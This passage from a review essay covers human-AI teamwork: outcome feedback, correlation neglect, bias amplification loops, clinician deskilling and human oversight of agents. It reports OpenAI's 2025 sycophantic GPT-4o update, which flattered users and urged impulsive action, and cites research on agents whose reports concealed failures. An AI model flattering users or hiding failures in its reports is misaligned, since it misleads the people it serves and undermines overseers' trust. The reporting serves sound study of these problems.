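People can learn when to trust a partner by finding out who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis rarely gave participants that chance. In their re-analysis of the same 74 papers, the typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten of the 74 had a condition in which participants found out the right answers.

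| Pair against the better partner | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcome feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. With explanations, it was associated with a *g* 0.60 higher (interval 0 to 0.94). This makes sense if feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. For example, someone might notice that a bird classifier tends to be wrong when its explanation mentions the background, and override it the next time. They would need to see both the explanations and the right answers to notice this.

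The data support that explanation only weakly. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between studies that differ in their tasks, people and AI systems. The 98 results with feedback come from ten studies, about ten from each, and results from the same study share its peculiarities, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of results in the table.

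Feedback may also have been more common where people were the stronger partner. That factor is associated with a difference of 1.00 in *g* (+0.46 when people were stronger, −0.54 when they were not), about three times the 0.34 that Berger and colleagues estimate for feedback. If, for example, people were the stronger partner in 60% of the results with feedback but only 26% of those without, the imbalance would account for the whole difference. Berger and colleagues adjusted for this factor and the other moderators from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction in all 12 statistical models. This makes it less likely that any one of these factors explains the difference, but ten studies are too few to adjust for several at once.

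In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to follow the better-performing AI system more closely when they had informative signals. Always following a stronger partner brings the pair up to that partner's level, which is zero on this scale. To score above zero, people have to learn where the AI system fails. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, money and immediate feedback made people more selective, but they still did no better with the assistant than alone.

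The benefit of feedback could be larger than the table shows, which would support Berger and colleagues, because most studies averaged performance over the whole session, including early cases before anyone had learned anything. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning feedback and explanations within one task and comparing the pair with each partner alone on the later cases. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

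### Two workflows for doctors and GPT-4

How the person and the model exchange opinions may also matter. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two workflows with 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose the most likely, and listed next steps.

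The AI system was GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a doctor. In the "AI-first" arm, the doctor pasted in the case and saw the system's analysis before answering. In the "AI-second" arm, the doctor answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted in the case and those answers, and could revise them. The system also produced a synthesis that listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors in the AI-second arm saw this automatically, and those in the AI-first arm could ask for it.

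| | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

These percentages are shares of the points on a 19-point marking scheme, not of correct diagnoses. The score for the AI alone is 90% in the paper's abstract, close to the median of 89.5%, and 87% in the results section. With either figure, the trial found augmentation but no complementarity. The AI's lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but the trial had only 30 AI answers, five for each case, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

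The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second doctors' own first answers, so some of their rise to 82% could be due to having a second look at the case. The ten-point advantage of the AI-first arm doesn't have this problem, because it compares doctors randomly assigned to different arms.

The two workflows' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first workflow scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Judging before seeing the AI's answer, one of the cognitive forcing methods described earlier, again brought no visible benefit.

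Part of the reason may be that, in one arm, the model saw the doctors' answers before it analysed the case. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each arm. When the system had already seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the AI-first arm. The researchers had told it to disregard those answers. This workflow may have limited how well the doctor and model could do together, because the model couldn't correct mistakes that it repeated. A simple remedy, which the trial did not test, would be to run the model on the case alone and show it the doctor's answers only afterwards.

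The synthesis may still have helped. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from giving doctors ordinary GPT-4, although the model alone scored about as well as in the later trial. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so the synthesis may not explain the difference in results. Comparisons between studies with and without feedback have the same weakness.

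### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and a model is less reassuring when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray triples the odds of a fracture, while the patient's lack of pain divides them by five. Starting from even odds, the chance of a fracture is 3/(3 + 5), or about 38%. An AI system then reports a fracture because of the same shadow. The report adds no new evidence, but a doctor who treats it as independent evidence of equal strength will raise her estimate to 9/(9 + 5), or about 64%.

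This mistake is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of when AI advice helps, with correlation neglect at its centre. The same MIT-led group applied the theory to data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

In the theory, a person and an AI system each see some of the available clues about a two-option question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let ℓ_H and ℓ_A be the log-odds that the person's and the AI's clues give to one of the options. Someone who ignores the overlap adds them up,

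ℓ_H + βℓ_A

and chooses according to whether the sum is positive or negative. Here β is the person's trust in the AI, with β = 1 for full weight. A perfectly rational person would adjust the weights for the overlap and never do worse on average than either partner. In this theory, then, pairs lose accuracy because of how people combine the evidence.

The table applies Kong and colleagues' formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time alone, ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight:

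| Overlap | The pair beats both partners if the AI alone is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | up to 86% of the time |
| 60% | 62% to 80% of the time |
| 90% | 74% to 77% of the time |

Advice from an AI below the range makes the person do worse, and an AI above it would do better alone. With 90% overlap, almost no AI is a suitable partner, and up to a point a more capable one does more harm because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

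But by the same formulas, the loss is small. Someone who gives the AI full weight loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone, and someone who gives it double weight can lose about 3.5 points. The theory therefore explains why pairs do less well than a strong AI system better than it explains why advice would make people much less accurate than they are alone.

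Kong and colleagues tested the theory on ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI model's answer and could change their own. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, they reached 85.1%, significantly less than the 88.4% the model scored alone. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, they reached 79.5%, not significantly different from the model's 78.7%.

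These people's main error was under-reliance, since they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it should have had. At that level of trust, double-counting makes a person worse off only if the overlap exceeds 86%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting did not harm them. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely. The experiment therefore could not test the prediction that correlation neglect causes harm.

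The 2.6-point gain in the pair's performance that Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) attributed to adjusting people's trust came from a simulation. When the person and GPT-4o disagreed on a question, the researchers replaced the person's final choice with a rule that picked the answer more likely to be right. The rule followed the model in 92% of disagreements, while the real participants did so in 70%. It reached 87.7%, no better than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants, who had seen Llama's actual answers and could judge the reasoning. The rule used only the model's usual accuracy on each question.

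Radiology offers better evidence that people neglect the overlap between a model's information and their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also misjudged how much the predictions added, because they treated them as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same images.

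### Pairs that look at pictures

The bird experiment shows that a person and a model together can do better than either alone on image tasks, but its AI system was an older classifier. Recent successes are harder to find, especially in randomised trials. Only one of the 21 studies in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* was a randomised trial. AI help made readers more accurate, especially less experienced ones, which is an example of augmentation.

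Some studies find that the pair wins on one measure and loses on another. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a type of bowel obstruction on children's X-rays:

| | Children with the condition identified | Children without it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
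| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |

With the AI system's help, the radiologists correctly cleared healthy children more often than they or the system did alone, but they missed more than half of the sick ones, most of whom the system would have caught. The system alone did better for screening, where a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm. Much of the improvement in clearing healthy children came from one radiologist who had raised many false alarms without help.

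Combining answers by calculation can work better than showing one partner's answer to the other. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) combined image classifications that people and models had made separately, weighting them by confidence, and found average gains of 2.1% to 5.8%. Because the partners never interacted, neither could defer to the other or talk the other out of a right answer. However, the method needs confidence that tracks accuracy, and GPT-5-mini's confidence did not track its accuracy on the questions used by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues.

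The clearest recent case of a person and a model doing better by working together live is a stock-management task that involved no images. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. Those who also had advice from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the person and the language model working separately with the same program (0.484). The statistical test accounts for differences between participants but not between situations, and the study used only three scenarios of demand and deliveries.

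## Feedback loops over months and across training rounds

Most experiments on people and models working together last a single session. Over months, each can change the other. A doctor who sees a model's recommendations every day may start to judge patients differently, and her decisions may become training data for the next model.

Three slow feedback loops should be considered separately. In the first, a model learns a slight bias from people's judgements, exaggerates it and passes it on to other people. In the second, developers train a model on users' approval, which makes it better at pleasing users. In the third, people who rely on a model lose some of their skill, which makes them worse at catching its errors.

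Demonstrating the first loop requires following a bias from people to a model and back to people. The second requires knowing how a company trained its model, and the third requires testing people without the model after they have worked with it for some time. Only the second has clearly occurred in a widely used product. The first has been produced in full only in the laboratory, although parts of it have been seen elsewhere. Evidence for the third is mixed, since doctors' unaided performance fell after they began using AI at four Polish clinics but not at three Norwegian ones.

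### How a model exaggerates a small bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people, 620 in the main studies and the rest in supplementary ones. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

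The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train an image classifier. On 300 new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so a bias of three percentage points had become one of 15. To find out why, they trained the same classifier on other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels (points) | Bias in the classifier (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
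| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels, 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

In the last row, the labels have nothing to do with the faces, so the best a classifier can do is answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. When nearly all the labels are correct, a classifier can decide most cases from the faces, and the slight excess of "more sad" has little influence. People's answers fell between these two extremes.

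The exaggeration therefore came from noise as well as bias, and it depended on the classifier having to give a single answer. If a system trained on the random labels had instead output a 53% chance of "more sad", it would have passed the bias on without increasing it.

### How people absorb the bias

Working alone, fifty new participants judged 150 groups of faces and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 groups. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own.

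The share of "more sad" first answers averaged 56.3%, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations, and rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these answers before seeing the classifier's output for those faces, so copying can't explain the increase.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with human partners in place of the classifier, and also told some participants that a human partner was an AI system or the reverse:

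| Partner | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points) | Answers changed when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Classifier | Human | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 (not significant) | 11.3% |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answers immediately. They did so almost as often for a person described as AI as for the classifier itself. The lasting shift depended more on the partner's actual answers than on the label.

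The human partners answered "more sad" only 54.8% of the time, so they had little bias to pass on. The first and last rows therefore don't show that people pick up bias more readily from a machine than from an equally biased person. The two classifier rows are a better comparison because the answers were the same in both, and labeling them "human" reduced the shift by about 40%. The rest of the difference between the first and last rows arose because the classifier had turned a weak bias into a strong and consistent one.

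A second experiment tested whether any source of error would have the same effect. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. They worked in turn with an accurate program, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one whose errors were equally large but went in both directions. They decided how much weight to give each program before seeing its answer.

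With the biased program, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high, a change of 0.28 standard deviations. The program with errors in both directions did not cause this shift. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the biased program overestimated by 5.0 points on average, and the error grew by about a point per block.

The loop can also improve judgement. Interacting with the accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (0.32 standard deviations), and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. The biased program made people's estimates more lopsided, but their average error was no larger than before. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

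The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then chose again. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% after. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The change differed between the groups by 0.46 standard deviations.

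A control group that saw a balanced set of managers would have been more informative. Comparing against patterns can't show whether the imbalance in the images caused the shift or whether people guessed what the researchers expected after seeing so many managers. The second round of choices also came right after the images, and Glickman and Sharot say further research has to establish how long such effects last.

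### Whether the bias would keep growing

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their main experiments cover only one pass through the feedback loop. The people who had worked with the classifier did not then supply training data for a new one.

A rough calculation can estimate whether a bias would grow in another round of training. Let *m* be the factor by which the model multiplies the bias in its training data, and *h* the share of the model's bias that people absorb. The bias grows if *mh* is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. In the face experiment, *m* was about 5 and *h* was 6.4/15.3, or about 0.42, so *mh* was about 2.1 and the bias would roughly double. With labels that were 97% correct, *m* was 1. If people absorbed the same share, *mh* would be about 0.42 and the bias would shrink.

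On these figures, the quality of the training labels determines whether a snowball effect occurs. The calculation assumes that *m* and *h* stay constant, which nobody has tested, and leaves out people's ability to correct themselves. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block but 51.9% afterwards, without any help.

### Evidence from other groups

Several other studies support the last step, in which people adopt a model's bias, but none repeats the whole chain. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI system gave correct advice except on samples in which 40% of the cells were dark, where it was always wrong. After 60 samples the researchers switched the system off, and the students classified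 25 more alone.

| What the 175 students were told | Errors on those samples with the AI | Errors on those samples afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |

Once they were working alone, students in the first group made errors on only 3% of the mirror-image samples (60% dark cells). These samples were just as hard, but the AI had classified them correctly, so the 19% error rate looks like a habit left over from its advice. The habit didn't spread to evenly mixed samples. The same group classified those in the AI's direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

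Telling students about the errors helped while the AI was on. After it was switched off, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning reduced the acquired bias. In a third, people with AI advice and a warning still made more errors than people without AI.

Biased advice can also weaken a bias that people already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes simulated recommendations that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. The two kinds of recommendation shifted people's decisions strongly in opposite directions, and a replication with twice as many people per group confirmed this. People saw the recommendations while deciding, so the results don't show what they would decide later without them.

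*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which participants mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased model almost exactly. It also argues that the resulting decisions return to the training data of later models, but it does not measure this. Findings on writing are more mixed. According to *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Baumler and Daumé found that stories people wrote with a model remained stereotyped even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype.

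Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports a change in vocabulary outside the laboratory. A Max Planck group analysed 740,000 hours of recorded talks and other speech from before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found that speakers had begun to use more of the words typical of language models, such as "delve" and "meticulous". This shows that models influence how people speak, but it doesn't show that they bias people's judgement. Vicente and Matute describe a more relevant case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

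Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for transferred bias on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made very similar errors on 568 questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards what eventually happened, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models.

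The test could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size that Spiro estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to defer to them. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, but GPT-4o did not appear until May 2024. The test could therefore detect an influence only if the early version of ChatGPT that forecasters could use had biases similar to GPT-4o's.

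### Training on approval

People's mistakes enter the training data unintentionally in the bias loop, whereas in the approval loop developers deliberately use people's reactions to measure quality. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer but, like the blind users' ratings of their app, it can't reflect errors the user hasn't noticed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o. The company takes a base model trained on large amounts of data, trains it further on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the model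 behaves.

The April 2025 update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while an agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the agreeable answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The agreeable answer earns the higher reward once *w* exceeds 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.30 and each of two changes adds 0.06, either change alone brings *w* to 0.36, and the candid answer still earns more. Both together bring *w*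 to 0.42, and training then favours the agreeable answer.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

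OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped it. The automated tests gave good results, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company gave that result more weight.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become a training reward. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. An independent check would have needed to measure something other than approval, such as how often the model endorsed a false claim.

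OpenAI's account is unusually detailed for a company describing its own mistake, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the problem and memory sometimes made it worse. The account gives no results for a version trained without the new reward, so the size of the ratings' contribution is unknown.

OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release and will test for sycophancy before each one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Giving it more weight should help with flattery that users tire of or advice they come to regret, but it would do less about errors they never discover.

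### Whether later models still please too much

Withdrawing one update did not remove the underlying tendency, which researchers had documented in commercial assistants in 2023. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and that small adjustments would not fully solve it.

A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses were common across leading models and could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, according to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. These responses also increased users' trust in, preference for and dependence on the model. If people prefer sycophantic responses that serve them badly, developers who train models on those preferences will keep encountering sycophancy.

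But the newer models differ. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' claims far more often than Claude Opus 5. Such tests show only how a model behaves, so they can't establish whether training on approval is responsible.

People may also give different feedback when they know that a model will learn from it. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment at Washington University in which players divided money. Those who believed they were training an AI system rejected unfair offers more often, even at their own expense, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept rejecting unfair offers more often afterwards. A user who clicks a thumbs-up probably isn't trying to teach the model anything like that.

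### Ratings of long conversations with pictures

A thumbs-up usually applies to one reply, but a user may care more about how the whole conversation turns out. InterMT, a dataset by Chen and colleagues, includes ratings of both. It has about 52,600 conversations, with an average of 5.3 images each, and 32,459 sets of human ratings. The raters scored single turns on four qualities, such as whether the picture fits the text, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the model recognised the crucial steps. They also wrote critiques and suggested improvements.

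Chen and colleagues found that individual replies could score well even as the conversation drifted from the user's request and left out key steps. Rewarding a model one reply at a time does little to discourage this.

Training on people's ratings of images may create a further problem. Ratings of how well an image matched the text were strongly correlated with ratings of its visual quality, by up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues infer that people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether it fits. The correlation could also arise because people give attractive pictures credit for accuracy they don't have. In that case, training on these ratings would teach a model to produce attractive diagrams more than correct ones.

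Rating only whole conversations doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict people's preferences and got better results by modelling ratings of single turns than by modelling ratings of whole conversations directly. But what a model learned from whole conversations transferred to single turns more easily than the reverse, which suggests collecting both kinds of rating.

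The data can't show whether users reward a multimodal model for agreeing with them about a photograph, because AI agents wrote both sides of the conversations and outside raters judged them. Approval is most likely to mislead when people rate a model that has just endorsed or contradicted their own opinion, and none of these raters were in that position.

### Loss of skill among Polish endoscopists

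The third loop doesn't require the model to change. Its best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience.

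| Without AI | Before (795 examinations) | After (648 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 (not significant) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which had changed slightly between the two periods. They found no sign of a fall in the detection of advanced adenomas, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

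The study is observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, most obviously workload. The doctors performed 795 of the examinations in the study before the system arrived and 1,382 afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it), an increase of 74%. The later total excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully regardless of AI.

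According to The Decoder, the study covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors. Their performance may have declined because they got used to a system that marks suspicious spots and searched less actively on days when it was off. After decades of practice, they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If they were just searching less actively, regular practice without AI, which experts quoted by The Decoder recommend, might restore their performance quickly.

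Whether such a loss outweighs the benefit depends on how often the clinic uses AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the rate rises by 8.1 points in examinations with AI and falls by 6.0 in those without it, the clinic's overall detection rate improves once it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations.

That may be too optimistic. If the doctors in the trials were already used to AI, their performance on days without it may have been below its original level. The true gain from AI would then be only about 2.1 points, and doctors would have to use it in about 74% of examinations to make up for the loss in the others. These figures combine different groups of doctors and patients, so they show only how much the answer depends on the comparison.

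### A Norwegian trial with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

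| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but found neither a lasting gain nor a loss in either group.

The 36.3% in the last column mostly reflects who did the examinations rather than a lasting gain. Three of the less experienced doctors, who had low detection rates from the start, performed only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. Among the other four, the rate rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. In the statistical model, which accounts for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 1.03 times the odds before (interval 0.79 to 1.34).

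For the experienced doctors, who are more like the Polish ones, the figure was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian group is therefore unlikely to have had a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

Several things could explain the difference. The Norwegian trial used a different AI system and counted polyps instead of adenomas. Its experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. Because the phases came in a fixed order and no group worked without AI the whole time, the trial can't separate the effect of practice from a loss of skill.

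Learning with AI from the start may have yet another effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

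Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study randomly assigned doctors to months with or without AI and then tested all of them unaided. Such a trial would deal with both the workload and the practice problem. It could also measure how well doctors catch the system's errors when it is on, which is what matters for the feedback loop. Both studies measured only how well doctors perform when it is off. A doctor who has stopped searching actively will presumably also miss the polyps that the system fails to mark, but neither study counted these.

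## Human oversight of models that act

In most of the experiments so far, a model gave an answer and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent is a model that can also act, using tools to run programs, edit files or send messages. Some agents operate a computer much as a person would. Software takes a screenshot, the model interprets it and chooses what to click or type, and the next screenshot shows the result. A long task can involve hundreds of these steps, most of them with nobody watching.

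When a model misreads a medicine label in a conversation, the user can still question the wrong answer, but an agent that misreads a button may delete a file before anyone has looked. A person watching the screen can see the click but not what the model took the button to be.

A person can also give feedback by approving or refusing an action that the agent proposes, interrupting the agent while it works, or taking over the next step. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied software developers who use agents and found at least four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the results. Developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence is about code, and much less is about agents that work from screenshots.

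### The argument for a person in the loop

People who recommend keeping a "human in the loop" accept that agents make mistakes. They argue that a person will catch the mistakes that matter, which depends on four premises:

1. The person sees the actions that matter.
2. The person can tell good actions from bad ones.
3. The person has the time and attention to do so.
4. The person can stop or redirect the agent before it does harm.

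All four premises must hold for the person to prevent a harmful action, so small weaknesses add up. If each premise holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the person prevents 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful actions. This product corresponds to *dr* in the accuracy formula, the chance that the person notices an error and the objection repairs it. Preventing two-thirds of harmful actions is worthwhile, unless an organisation assumes that the person will prevent nearly all of them and therefore gives the agent more dangerous work.

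In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace doubts about this argument to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In their summary of Bainbridge, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation. The system handles the routine cases, and the operator has to step in for the rare and difficult ones with the least preparation.

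### Whether the person sees what matters

An agent produces far more material than a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues list its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the settings it passes to them and its exchanges with other software, all generated faster than a person can read. Developers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. A summary written by the agent can't reliably replace the full record, because research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that some agents' reports concealed failures.

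*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users were often unaware when their oversight lapsed. Participants could describe reduced oversight but did not necessarily recognise it as it happened. A rule that tells users to pay more attention when they feel they are losing track would miss the lapses they do not notice.

Defenders of the argument can reply that people need to see only the actions with serious consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some support for this. It analysed 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way.

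A small share of actions can affect many tasks. If irreversible actions, 0.8% of the total, were spread evenly and a task took 100 actions, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share of tasks would be lower. Claude itself classified the actions, one at a time, which can miss damage from a series of individually harmless actions. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

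### Whether the person can tell good actions from bad

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested experts on an error that was easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told teachers that the proposal came from a human colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks, which ended up this far from the fair one on average:

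| Stated source of the proposed mark | Proposal too harsh | Proposal too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 1.38 points | 1.93 points |
| AI system | 1.58 points | 1.81 points |

When the proposal was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed an AI system had made it. The difference was 0.20 points in the raw averages and 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. The paper's figure of 22% comes from the adjusted difference. The label alone can therefore change how people review a proposal, although it made no significant difference when the proposal was lenient.

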